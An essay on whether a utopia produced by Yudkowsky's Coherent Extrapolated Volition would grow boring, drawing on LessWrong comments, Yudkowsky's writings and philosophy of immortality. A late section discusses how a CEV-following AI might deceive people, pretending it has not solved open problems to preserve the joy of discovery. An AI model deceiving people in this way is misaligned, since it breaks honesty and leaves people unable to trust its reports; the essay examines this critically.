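# Would a Utopia Chosen by Coherent Extrapolated Volition Become Boring?

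## The argument that a perfect world would bore us

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, assuming people could build one that reliably did what they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2004. The AI would work out what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on that, rather than on orders or a fixed list of moral rules. Many who discuss the idea picture the result as a utopia. One objection is that human brains get used to whatever is good, so any utopia would become boring, and that changing the brain to prevent this would make it a utopia for somebody else.

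Alexander Kruel raised this objection in a few sentences of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, posted around the end of 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Kruel's main complaint was that what people want depends on their circumstances. A forager cares about the hunt and becoming chief, but the same person, raised elsewhere, might care about whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) eventually goes dark. Kruel denied that either is what the person "really" wants. He added that people who knew more and thought faster would stop desiring what they had learned and get bored with anyone like their former selves.

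Readers then applied the idea to simpler animals. One thought a utopia for dogs would be easy to design and that the dogs would probably not complain about it afterwards. Another warned against confusing that with what the dogs would willingly choose. On *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm, a commenter wrote that a worm altered enough to enjoy a utopia would no longer be the same worm. The commenter thought humans are in much the same position, because they would need "different neural architecture" to avoid getting bored, which misses the point of a utopia for humans as they are now. Someone replied that a utopia is, by definition, something people would want and not get bored with. Another reply countered that human brains do not allow such a thing: "Heaven would become boring; Hell would become bearable." The same commenter added that if the perfect place has to alternate wonderful events with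 horrible ones, it sounds a lot like Earth.

The idea that a perfect world would bore us is common, and it rests on claims about human psychology that people can check, though nobody in this exchange offered any evidence about brains. We need more detail about the proposal to see what the idea would mean for CEV.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He thinks that somebody who knows where the diamond is and simply hands over box A has not helped Fred. He describes the problem in several ways: Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, he will later wish he had taken box B, he wanted the box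 with the diamond all along, and he would have picked box B if he had known the facts. These all favor box B, but the same considerations might conflict for a utopia, since a well-informed person could choose one and still find it boring forty years later.

To get from a person to a volition, an AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. It would take in knowledge of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, and give back an estimate of what Fred would want. The definition of CEV is a list of conditions on that procedure, in language that Yudkowsky himself describes as poetic. Four of them concern how to improve on people's present wishes:

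- Knew more. Fred, once he learns where the diamond is, asks for box B.
- Thought faster. Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought they would see, and prefer, a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking better as well as faster.
- Were more the people we wished we were. Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
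- Had grown up farther together. People change one another's minds, and the AI should not model the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

The third condition matters most for boredom because it includes wishes about one's own desires, such as the wish to be less restless.

The remaining conditions cover how to combine people's wishes and how to run the procedure. If the extrapolation diverges because humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave options open. Wishes also have to cohere, which is different from winning a majority vote, because a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. A later account of CEV on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree in not wanting an AI to turn them into paperclips,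 while no amount of extrapolation settles the best pizza topping. Where there is no agreement, the AI should not act. People's own extrapolated views determine which of their desires count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people turn out to want that. Yudkowsky also intends the procedure to act on regret that it can foresee.

The extrapolated self has to judge what the present, slower and more ignorant self should get, not what it would enjoy itself. A commenter made this point in reply to Kruel, who seems to have misread the plan when writing that someone who already knew a film wouldn't watch it. People can recommend a film to a friend without wanting to see it again. So the boredom of an extrapolated self that has seen everything is no reason to think the people it advises will be bored.

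Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability. For example, we might only be able to say that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want a banana if he gets one, but will complain indignantly that he wanted one if he doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person it is attributed to. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need a long education and a lot of argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

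Muddle is the measure closest to the objection from the thread. Somebody who wants good things only until they arrive is muddled in the same way Fred is about the banana, and the remark about heaven amounts to saying that people are like this about nearly everything good. Distance is relevant to the proposed cure. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our remote future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, there would be a weak case for giving people today a form of contentment that only a greatly altered mind could appreciate.

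When he revised the essay, he reconsidered where such rules belong. He saw that he had mixed two purposes. One was to describe an initial dynamic, the first procedure that an AI would run to work out what people want, which might then replace itself with something they prefer. The other was to describe what he called a "Nice Place to Live". He put most of the cautious treatment of distant wishes in the second category. He also put his suggestions for the place there, which were to have a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand in a reasonable time, and not to try to optimize every detail of individual lives.

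A "utopia chosen by CEV" means whatever outcome the procedure would produce, and nobody knows what that is. It could be a managed paradise, or something much closer to present life without aging and disease. The heaven described in the thread, where wonderful things keep happening to people, is one guess among many, and probably one of the easier ones to get bored in.

CEV is also a long-term proposal. According to the Alignment Forum account, it is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, which should instead be a system that carries out limited tasks. People still debate CEV, and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists posts on the subject from as late as April 2026.

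### The argument in four premises

Filled out a little, the two comments make what one can call the habituation argument:

1. A lasting good state stops pleasing a brain like ours.
2. No pattern of good events avoids this unless it has bad ones mixed in.
3. So only an altered brain could stay content.
4. A utopia for altered brains is not a utopia for us.

If all four hold, no utopia can stay good for people with present human brains. An AI acting on CEV could give them a perfect world that becomes boring or a mixed world with real suffering, or it could create a perfect world for their replacements.

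The argument's premises need a factual answer, because a definition of "utopia" can't refute them. One commenter in the thread said that a boring world isn't a utopia, so CEV wouldn't choose it, but this only settles how to use the word and doesn't show that any world fits the description. Another considered a similar argument, that if having no meaningful problems is itself a problem, then a world with every problem solved has solved that one too. The commenter then saw that a system could, without contradiction, bring people's surroundings to 99% of the best possible and in doing so create a crippling ennui that it couldn't cure.

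The argument works only if pleasure fades to nothing, or close to it. People may take less pleasure in a new house after two years than on the day they moved in, but still more than they took in the old one. If pleasure in utopia fades only that much, utopia is somewhat less delightful than its designers hoped but still far better than the alternatives.

The argument also needs the fading to stop there, and the line about hell makes that harder to defend. If people adapt fully to everything, good and bad, then heaven ends up feeling the same as any other lasting condition, which gives nobody a reason to prefer Earth. To conclude that people are better off with some horrible events, the argument has to add that contrast keeps pleasure alive. It isn't obvious why it should, since a steady alternation of good and bad is also a lasting pattern, and a brain that gets used to everything might get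 used to that.

The argument seems to depend mostly on its second premise, because a utopia doesn't have to be a state. It could be a long and varied run of events, such as learning new skills, making new friends and eating dinner after a day's walk. Whether such a life has "bad ones mixed in" depends on what counts as bad. The walker was hungry before dinner, and people who play chess lose games. If hunger and lost games are enough, the premise is easy to believe but does little to count against utopia, since hardly anyone would refuse the name to a world in which people sometimes lose at chess. The comment in the thread, however, was about horrible things. That version is true only if ordinary appetite, effort and failure are too mild, and people need something like bereavement or disease to go on enjoying their lives. This is a much bolder claim, and the argument's force depends on it.

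The third premise follows from the first two only if "a brain like ours" covers the whole range of human brains. People differ a lot in how cheerful they are and how easily they get bored. If some people stay content for decades unaltered, then the others would need to become more like them, and calling that a different neural architecture overstates the change. This weakens the fourth premise, which is most persuasive when the altered being is very strange. Hardly anyone thinks that a gloomy person who becomes cheerful has died and been replaced by a stranger who gets the benefits. But "for us" can mean for the same individuals, for people with the same values, or for members of the same species, and whether the premise is true may depend on which is meant.

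### Three complaints in one word

People who say a perfect world would be boring may mean any of three things. They may mean that pleasure fades, as when a sea view delights someone in the first month but goes unnoticed by the second year. They may mean that nothing holds their attention, not even a book or a conversation. Or they may mean that nothing seems worth doing, however pleasant and busy the days are. These problems often occur separately. A waiting room bores people within ten minutes, long before any pleasure has had time to fade. A potter may have stopped noticing her comfortable house years ago and still spend whole days absorbed in her work. A retired surgeon can enjoy golf and concentrate hard on it, yet think it pointless.

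Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for this fading, in which the pleasure or displeasure from a lasting change in circumstances weakens over time. The term covers both halves of the remark about heaven and hell. A set point is a more specific idea, the personal level of well-being to which, on some theories, people return after good or bad events. Adaptation doesn't require a set point, since pleasure might fade partway and then level off. Nor does a set point have to be low. If a cheerful woman moves into a palace and is back to her usual cheerfulness a year later, the palace has added nothing lasting to her mood, but she isn't bored there either. Even complete adaptation would therefore show only that heaven would come to feel normal, which for some people is quite good, rather than that it would become boring.

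Felt boredom, by contrast, is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged by what one is doing and failing to be. A person who sits contentedly doing nothing is not bored, because that want is missing. Felt boredom also differs from objective monotony, which is repetitiveness in a life, whether or not the person living it minds. Someone who forgot each day overnight could live the same Tuesday for a thousand years without ever feeling bored, and an onlooker might still think it a poor sort of life. An AI that removed people's capacity to feel bored would end the feeling without making their lives less monotonous.

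We can also distinguish liking, the pleasure of having or doing a thing, from wanting, the desire for it. They usually go together, but an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure, and many people would enjoy a concert that they can't be bothered to go to. A utopia could fail because its inhabitants keep chasing things that no longer please them, or because they enjoy everything they are given but feel no desire for any of it. The second problem is closer to apathy than to faded pleasure and would presumably need a different remedy.

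Commenters in the LessWrong thread wrote more about the complaint that nothing would be worth doing than about the remark about heaven. One worried that discovery would lose its value once a process existed that could find anything out. Any remaining ignorance would be an artificial barrier, kept only because humanity had decided to work things out for itself. The commenter asked what a Nobel prize in economics would be worth if building the AI had already taught humanity all the economics there is. Another commenter was less troubled, pointing out that art, sport, games and competition would go on much as before, and was content with problems that people had set for themselves. A third replied that if the availability of answers turned out to be an important human problem, a system built to solve human problems would make the answers unavailable.

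This worry has little to do with habituation. It would arise on the first day of utopia, when every pleasure was still new, and even in people whose brains never adapted to pleasure. Conversely, people with plenty of important work could still grow tired of every comfort. A reply to one of these complaints may therefore not answer the others.

Studies that follow people for years after an improvement in their lives test the first premise, as do experiments that repeat a pleasure many times. Experiments that vary or space out pleasures bear on the second, and so do formal models of how pleasure fades and how fast novelty runs out. The useful cases for the third are people whose good mood is unusually persistent without any engineering. The fourth is mainly philosophical, though surveys can show what people say they would accept.

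## What extrapolated volition would do about boredom it could foresee

The direct reply to the habituation argument is that an AI acting on CEV should foresee the boredom. If people ask for a life of perfect ease but would be sick of it within ten years, they are in the same position as Fred asking for box A. An AI that knows this should not simply give them what they asked for.

Yudkowsky designed CEV with this sort of mistake in mind. Arguing against people who wanted to give a superintelligence a short list of moral principles, he pointed out that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so a list that captured ten of them well would still ignore the others. He mentions the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all pain and distress without regard for their liberty. A list could just as easily omit our liking for new things, and an AI instructed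 only to keep people safe and comfortable might well produce the dull paradise that the LessWrong commenters had in mind. CEV starts from whole human minds, so it should account for their tendency to get bored. Yudkowsky writes, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

He also answered people who reject CEV because they imagine it producing a nasty result. He said the AI would be extrapolating from the part of them that looks at the imagined world and says "Yuck". By that reasoning, each person's sense that heaven would be tedious is a small reason for the AI not to build one.

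### Why a "no" carries further than a "yes"

Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to block a shared wish than to establish one. A warning rules out a small share of the possible futures, whereas steering humanity into one particular future gives up nearly all the others. Warnings therefore need less agreement, and they can come from more remote versions of ourselves. The AI would need much more confidence and agreement to act on a recommendation like "This is the most absorbing life you could have" than on a warning like "You will be miserable there by the tenth year." So CEV should be better at keeping people out of particular dull worlds than at finding the most interesting one.

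Many forecasts will be too uncertain to support a warning or a recommendation. LessWrong's encyclopedia quotes a clarification by Yudkowsky that the AI should then keep several acceptable routes open without choosing between them. In the 2004 essay, he writes that a young AI that finds people's wishes too chaotic should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way rather than guess.

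This preference for warnings is less secure than it looks, because Yudkowsky moved it, with other rules, to the Nice Place to Live when he revised the essay. He had realized that if positive changes need very broad agreement, people may find it too hard to replace a flawed initial dynamic with a better one. He would keep such rules in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it harder to rewrite. The initial dynamic still includes the more general idea that we may not want an AI to do things in our name that we will predictably regret.

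### Ten years of ease, step by step

Imagine that the AI is considering a plan in which machines do all the work and everyone gets a fine house, good food and endless entertainment for nothing. It might proceed like this:

1. It starts with present wishes. Many people would accept the plan today, especially the tired ones.
2. It forecasts what they would think later. Yudkowsky describes the ideal calculation as giving a mind new knowledge, letting it think for a year, and seeing what its opinions would be after fifty years of growing up. The AI only approximates this, and mostly for whole populations. His example of a usable result is 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. Suppose the AI is that sure that about 80% would call their lives dull after ten years.
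3. It checks whether they would regret the plan, since people can be bored without regretting anything. A retired miner with nothing to do may still be very glad to be out of the pit. Suppose that in this case most people really would wish the plan had never gone ahead.
4. It checks the distance. Would people today accept the complaint if somebody explained it to them? Probably, because most of them have had a holiday that went on too long. The complaint therefore keeps nearly all its weight.
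5. It revises the plan. The complaint is about having nothing to do, so the houses and the food can stay. In the new version machines clean the sewers, while people run the schools and build their own boats. Anyone who would still rather rest can rest.
6. It forecasts again, and goes on revising until it finds no regret strong and widespread enough to block the plan.

The last step might never end, because the AI's plan is one of the main causes of the future it is forecasting, so every revision to the plan changes the forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still working out the order of the steps to keep the calculation from looping forever.

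Another difficulty is that predicting precisely how somebody would feel after ten years of ease might require an AI to simulate that person in so much detail that the simulation was conscious. Someone would then really have spent ten years being bored. Yudkowsky thought that banning conscious simulations might limit how well the AI could predict individuals, and he worried that it might also introduce systematic biases. But he expected that forecasts for humanity as a whole could still be good enough.

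The AI also has to separate the complaints of people who would live in the new world from the reactions of people looking at it from outside. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, where even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks something about a good future is certain to horrify us too. Our dislike of a proposed utopia is therefore weak evidence that its inhabitants would dislike it, and that includes our suspicion that it sounds boring. (Whether a better-informed version of a person can judge for the ordinary one is a separate dispute.)

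### People who want things only until they have them

The procedure worked in this case because there was a plan that people would not regret. Muddle, where people would regret every available plan, is harder. Suppose the only plans are comfort and hardship, and people living under either one would want the other. An AI that simply revised its plan after every complaint it foresaw would switch between the two forever.

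Sometimes a person's wants seem muddled only because they are badly described. A stamp collector who loses interest in each stamp as soon as it is in the album is muddled if she wants to own stamps, but not if she wants to collect them. If she wants to collect them, an AI that delivered every stamp in the world to her would ruin her hobby. Some of what people call getting bored with good things may happen for the same reason: they wanted to do something and were given the result instead.

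Other people are muddled and hate being that way. A man who envies every job but his own may wish he were different. CEV takes account of that wish because it asks what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were, just as it sets aside Fred's hatred of Steve. Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely modified themselves, this kind of regret would seem as ordinary as regret over picking the wrong box. This does lead toward altering people, which the habituation argument counts as making a utopia for somebody else. However, the man is asking for the change himself, and he wants to lose a trait he already regards as a fault.

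Muddle that survives both treatments creates a problem for Yudkowsky's rules, because muddled opposition to a plan is supposed to count for less, yet the forecast complaints of bored people were meant to protect them from a dull utopia. If they would complain just as loudly about every alternative, the AI should discount their complaints, and it might go ahead with the pleasant world while expecting plenty of grumbling. This is probably the right result, since someone who would be equally bored anywhere is still better off without arthritis. But the promise to change the rules in advance then protects people only from boredom they could have avoided.

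### The least boring world available

The reply from predictable regret is not enough to show that CEV would avoid a boring world. If everything else is equal, CEV should favor the world whose inhabitants would least regret it because of boredom, but they might still regret it strongly. If the habituation argument is right about present human brains, boredom would cause strong regret in every pleasant world the AI could bring about, however carefully it chose. The reply therefore also needs the premise that the AI could bring about at least one world that isn't boring, which depends on facts about brains and on whether novelty runs out.

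Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want the AI to satisfice, or settle for something good enough, rather than find the best possible world. It would give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave people to do their own work and decide their own futures. He also accepted that the procedure might not find anything humanity coherently wanted, and that forcing an answer would then be a mistake. If people turned out not to want their extrapolated wishes carried out, the AI should replace itself with something they did want, or shut down.

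This limits the force of the habituation argument. If one option is to leave things roughly as they are, and the forecasts are reasonably accurate, people should not end up with a world they would regret more than the present one. At worst, they would be as bored as they are now but have less disease. That would disappoint anyone who was promised paradise, but it is hardly a reason to give the AI a different goal. All of this assumes that the procedure works, and Yudkowsky says that the problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined.

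### If a machine already knows the answers

Forecasting might come too late to prevent one loss. The commenter under Kruel's post who saw any remaining ignorance as an artificial barrier thought the problem was that such a machine existed at all. When others suggested that CEV would notice this and choose a more exciting world, the commenter replied that it would have to turn itself off. The only other escape the commenter could see was for people to become superintelligences themselves. On this view, the harm is done once the machine exists, and the machine can't undo it by changing its plans for the world.

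One answer in the thread was that the artificiality begins earlier, when humanity becomes able to build such a machine. If we could build a machine that cured every disease and decided not to, the diseases that remained would also be a matter of choice. This is a good point, since it means refusing to build the machine would not bring back the old sort of problem.

Another suggestion was that the machine could stop taking requests, and Yudkowsky wanted something close to this. He guessed that a CEV that argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt them, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He thought it should "shut up and help". That removes the temptation to look things up, though people would still know that the machine had probably worked out the answer. Yudkowsky gives this objection some support in *31 Laws of Fun*, his 2009 advice on imagining a world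 where people might want to live. He says that offering people a way to bypass a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they never use it. A solution that nobody offers may do less harm. People enjoy crosswords knowing that the setter has the answers, and chess knowing that a phone could beat them. An economist who entered the field to reduce poverty is in a different position, because she cared about the result, which the machine has either already provided or is keeping from her.

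The machine could also confine itself to setting background rules, which Yudkowsky describes as something like laws of nature rather than regulations. One rule of our present world is that people grow old, weaken and die, and he would like the opposite. If the machine only set a few fixed rules like this, it would not have arranged any particular family quarrel or leaking boat. It could have chosen rules under which boats never leak, so an objector can still hold it responsible for the leak. But allowing a difficulty is different from staging one. Hardly anyone thinks that climbing a mountain is fake because the government could have built a road to the top.

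Leaving problems to people is harder to defend as a general policy. One commenter imagined a machine that refused to solve one problem until humanity had solved another. This seems open to the same complaint it was meant to answer, because people would be solving the second problem only to meet the machine's condition. A more sensible version would have the machine handle the most pressing problems and leave the less urgent ones to people. It couldn't leave cancer uncured to give researchers a purpose, because patients would already be suffering, but it could leave people to write their own songs and bring up their own children.

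The objection also treats as one three things that people may want from discovery: the result, the distinction of finding it first, and the pleasure of understanding it. An oracle takes away the distinction and makes human researchers unnecessary for the result. But people can still enjoy understanding a proof that a machine found, just as students can enjoy geometry that others worked out more than two thousand years ago. Very few people are ever first to discover anything, so the loss would fall mainly on professional researchers and people like them. For them it might be serious, and there may be no full remedy.

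Yudkowsky described the arrangement as a temporary breathing space in which humanity could grow up, with direct voting taking over once people were wise enough that their decisions matched their volitions. If people's understanding caught up with the machine's, the gap that bothered the commenter would close.

### Yudkowsky's advice on designing a utopia

The 2009 list is the closest Yudkowsky comes to describing a world that would not become dull. He begins by telling readers to imagine a typical day for someone who has been adapting to utopia for a while, rather than the moment of hearing the good news. Gold streets and no more work sound wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but they might not be much fun two months later. Yudkowsky therefore treats people's tendency to get used to things as a constraint on the design from the start.

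Much of his advice is about challenge. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, so he would replace drudgery with better work rather than just remove it. Life should keep supplying new experiences, preferably ones that teach people something, at a rate that suits how fast they learn. Becoming more intelligent makes people bored sooner, but it also lets them take on problems they couldn't have understood before. He thinks people should grow smarter gradually, and that their lives should keep improving in pleasantly surprising ways. What they do should also have lasting consequences, because a series of great games doesn't make a life story.

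Yudkowsky also wants people to live by their own strength. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors strung their own bows and played their own music, while the inhabitants of imagined utopias tend to press buttons that do things they don't understand. He would ask what people could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build, and he thinks they should become more formidable over time. He also thinks nobody should arrange people's lives so thoroughly that they no longer need to plan, which brings him back to stable rules that are the same for everyone.

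He largely agrees with the worried commenter about being overshadowed, since he thinks most people don't like sharing a playing field with vastly superior minds. He thinks we could either change people's emotions so that they no longer mind being unnecessary, or keep the superior minds well away from what people are doing. His general advice favors the second option, because he would always look for a change to the environment before changing minds, and he prefers small mental changes to big ones. Ordinary human company also helps because, as he tells novelists, life won't become boringly easy for characters as long as they can make things difficult for each other.

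None of this requires the horrible events that another commenter thought people would need. Yudkowsky describes one version of a better world in which someone who touches a hot stove gets a painful blister, but nobody spends the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds. Another version has no pain at all. He doesn't say which he would choose in reality, though he thinks fiction needs some pain.

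The list is advice, partly for novelists, and includes no evidence that people living this way would stay interested. Some of the rules are also in tension with each other. Cleverer people use up novelty faster, and stronger people can build more dangerous things and so may need more protection from themselves. Yudkowsky jokingly leaves satisfying all the rules at once as an exercise for the reader.

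The rules also don't predict what CEV would choose. In 2004, Yudkowsky kept this sort of detail out of the initial dynamic because it was guesswork, added complexity and would be hard to remove once built in. He also thought speculating about it was too much fun, so to discourage people he announced that members of one mailing list would have to donate to his institute before arguing about what CEV would produce. A donation of $10 covered 48 hours, $50 covered a month, $200 covered a year, and $1,000 covered all the time until the Singularity, the expected arrival of superintelligence.

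### What alignment papers in 2026 make of CEV

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) borrows from CEV and calls it a historical precursor of its own program, which is to build AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm. The group, which includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, focuses on the systems people use now and does not assume that anyone could extrapolate human flourishing to a coherent endpoint. They aim at a plural target that changes over time, with individuals and communities deciding for themselves what their AI should help them pursue.

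An AI that follows people's changing aims would help with boredom up to a point, because people easily tire of a fixed heaven and this AI would not commit them to one. But if they tire of every aim soon after reaching it, new aims will only relieve their boredom briefly. The contrast with CEV is also smaller than it seems, since Yudkowsky allowed that there might be no coherent answer and wanted the AI to keep options open where people's wishes diverge.

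Laukkonen and colleagues also point out that what users prefer often differs from what is good for them. For example, people may prefer a quick answer over real understanding. This is a small, everyday version of the worry about the oracle that doesn't require a superintelligence. An AI that always gave people the quick answer could take a good deal of discovery out of their lives without anyone deciding that it should.

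Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Its standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, and applying that standard means solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They propose training AI for competence while requiring it to be factually accurate, honest and lawful, and not even humanity's idealized wishes could override these constraints. They note that CEV already includes accuracy and competence, because it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Honesty is less certain, because an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve of some kindly deception.

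Boredom is a plausible reason for such a deception. An AI could protect the joy of discovery by pretending it had not solved the great open problems, and people might, on reflection, want it to pretend. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI decline to answer, but not claim to have no answer. If the AI declined honestly, people would still know it was withholding something, which is what the commenter on LessWrong minded. CEV might permit the lie if people would want it.

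## Philosophical arguments about endless good lives

An AI that foresees boredom can prevent it only if some pleasant world exists that people would not tire of. For fifty years philosophers have argued about a harder version of this problem, whether anybody could live forever without getting bored. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that nobody could, and most of the later discussion responds to him.

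### Williams's dilemma

Williams took his title from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In the play, a sixteenth-century emperor's physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos, who then lives for three hundred years without ageing, under a series of names with the initials EM. By the time the play is set, she is cold and indifferent, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams says she is 342 and stopped ageing at 42, but in the play she is 337 and looks thirty-odd. John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin mention the slip in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014) and add that Williams was 42 himself when he gave the lecture.

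Williams thought EM was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened. He explained her boredom by distinguishing two sorts of desire. People want food, shelter and painkillers because they expect to go on living, so these conditional desires give them no reason to go on living. Categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, do give them a reason. Williams thought EM had run out of categorical desires.

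His argument is a dilemma, and we can set it out like this:

1. A person with a fixed character can find only a limited range of things worth living for.
2. If she lives forever with that character, she will exhaust them and have no reason to go on.
3. If her character changes enough to give her new interests, she will turn into someone she now has no reason to want to be.
4. So nobody has good reason to want an endless life.

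This argument resembles the last two premises of the habituation argument, that only an altered brain could stay content and that a utopia for altered brains is not for us. In both, people must choose between staying themselves and staying interested. But Williams doesn't claim that pleasure fades. EM could have enjoyed her first two hundred years as much as anyone ever has and still have run out of things to live for, so studies showing that people keep enjoying good things for decades would not refute him.

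Williams's argument does need endless time, which a utopia doesn't have to provide. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish medical immortality, or freedom from aging and disease, from true immortality, where nothing can kill you. They quote an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that a medically immortal person would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. An AI could make accidents rarer, but it would still only have to keep people interested for a finite time. EM lost interest after about three hundred years, which Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think is implausibly soon. She is also a character in a play, so her case is evidence of what Williams found believable, not of what happens to people.

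### Pleasures that people can repeat

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), Fischer had already argued against the claim that a person with a fixed character runs out of interests. He agrees that some pleasures are self-exhausting. For example, a man who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he can do it has no reason to climb it again. Other pleasures, such as good meals, music, sex and prayer, are repeatable. Fischer thinks that if an endless life contained enough of these, sensibly varied and spaced out, we would have no more reason to expect boredom in it than in a life of normal length. The philosopher Corliss Lamont made the same point about water, which he still loved after drinking it for sixty-two years.

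Lamont's example shows that repetition doesn't have to cause boredom. It also shows that some repeatable pleasures depend on a mild, recurring need, like the walker's hunger before dinner. A utopia that abolished thirst might therefore abolish the pleasure of drinking too.

A defender of Williams could object that these pleasures only satisfy conditional desires, since hardly anybody lives for the sake of a glass of water. Fischer answers by imagining a healthy immortal who lives comfortably, has a few very pleasant meals and concerts every week, and has great sex once a month, forever. He admits that this life lacks love, achievement and helping others, which people care about a great deal. He claims only that such a person would have some reason to prefer living to dying. This seems right, and it is enough to refute Williams's claim that nobody would have a reason to go on, though a life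 that is better than death could still be far from utopia.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin therefore add projects that are about other people and the world, such as curing diseases, writing novels and keeping up friendships. They suspect that pessimists picture these projects as books in a large but fixed collection, which an immortal reader is bound to finish. But people keep writing new novels while the reader works through the old ones, and a reader with more experience of life may find new things in a book she has read before. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that after billions of great paintings, the next one might be new, but not in a way that could still engage anybody. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that Kagan is treating a painting as if it were a piece of information. They say it would be bizarre to announce that you have had many friends and have gotten everything you can out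 of friendship.

Friendship is a better example than medical research of something that could stay interesting in a utopia. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin expect medical researchers to stay busy because new viruses keep appearing, but a superintelligent AI might cure diseases faster than they appear. They concede that the library picture may fit fundamental truths, because physicists might one day complete their theory, but reply that applying such a theory to social problems would still be interesting. That work might be interesting, but the AI could probably do it too.

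1000-Word Philosophy's introductory essay *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) covers two further replies to Williams. One is that some desires can't be exhausted. For example, it is hard to imagine that a scientist who wants to understand the universe would ever finish. The other is that people would eventually forget having satisfied a desire and could then pursue it again. But forgetting would only keep them from feeling bored, and their lives would still be objectively monotonous.

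### If there is always more time

Other philosophers worry that immortals would have plenty to live for but never get around to it. Todd May points out that he had to choose between being a philosopher and being a novelist, while an immortal could be one and then the other. This would remove a painful kind of regret, but May thinks it would also make friendships and other relationships less serious, because there would always be time for new ones. Martha Nussbaum argues that people put so much into raising a child or loving someone partly because they know they can't do it indefinitely many times. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call the resulting listlessness "motivation-boredom" and reply that only true immortality would produce it. EM wasn't truly immortal, because she could have died at any time, for example by falling off a horse.

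However, the risk of a fatal accident doesn't seem to be enough to motivate people. The prospect of dying in about 5,775 years gives nobody a reason to start a novel this week, and an AI that made people safer would make death even more remote. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin make a stronger argument when they compare EM with us. In the most developed countries, life expectancy rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 76 by the end of the century, and the extra years don't seem to have left people unable to start projects. Many deadlines also have nothing to do with death. For example, a child is four for only one year, however long her parents live.

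### Being bored with everything

Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), dispute that a person who runs out of new experiences must become bored with life. They distinguish situational boredom, a response to a particular thing such as a long lecture, from habitual boredom, a lasting lack of interest in nearly everything. EM suffers from habitual boredom. Repetition can make people bored with a particular thing, but Bortolotti and Nagasawa argue that Williams gives no good reason to think it must make them bored with everything.

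This is another objection to the claim about fixed characters, and it is fairly strong because some people are bored amid endless opportunities while others stay interested in a small garden. One answer is that boredom might spread, so that somebody who tired of gardening, then chess, then travel could end up tired of everything. Only evidence about real people can show how often that happens. Another answer is that EM may have been right that nothing left was worth her while, in which case her mood was not the real problem, and a drug that cheered her up would have made her wrong about what her life still offered.

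Williams also set a very high standard by requiring an endless life to include something that would make boredom unthinkable. Mikel Burley (2009) describes Fischer's reply that nobody demands this of an ordinary life, which can include plenty of boredom and still be worth living. The loss of all one's categorical desires might also be temporary. An immortal could put up with a dull decade if she had reason to think that something would interest her afterwards.

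A. G. Gorman (2017) reads Williams in a way that avoids the charge of judging long lives more harshly than short ones. But Gorman concludes that even the best version of the argument supports only the weaker claim that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This claim is much less of a threat to utopia. The bet is frightening if you can't get out of it, but EM could stop taking the elixir, and people in a utopia could be free to leave. An AI that was good at forecasting regret could also tell people more about their chances of enjoying an endless life.

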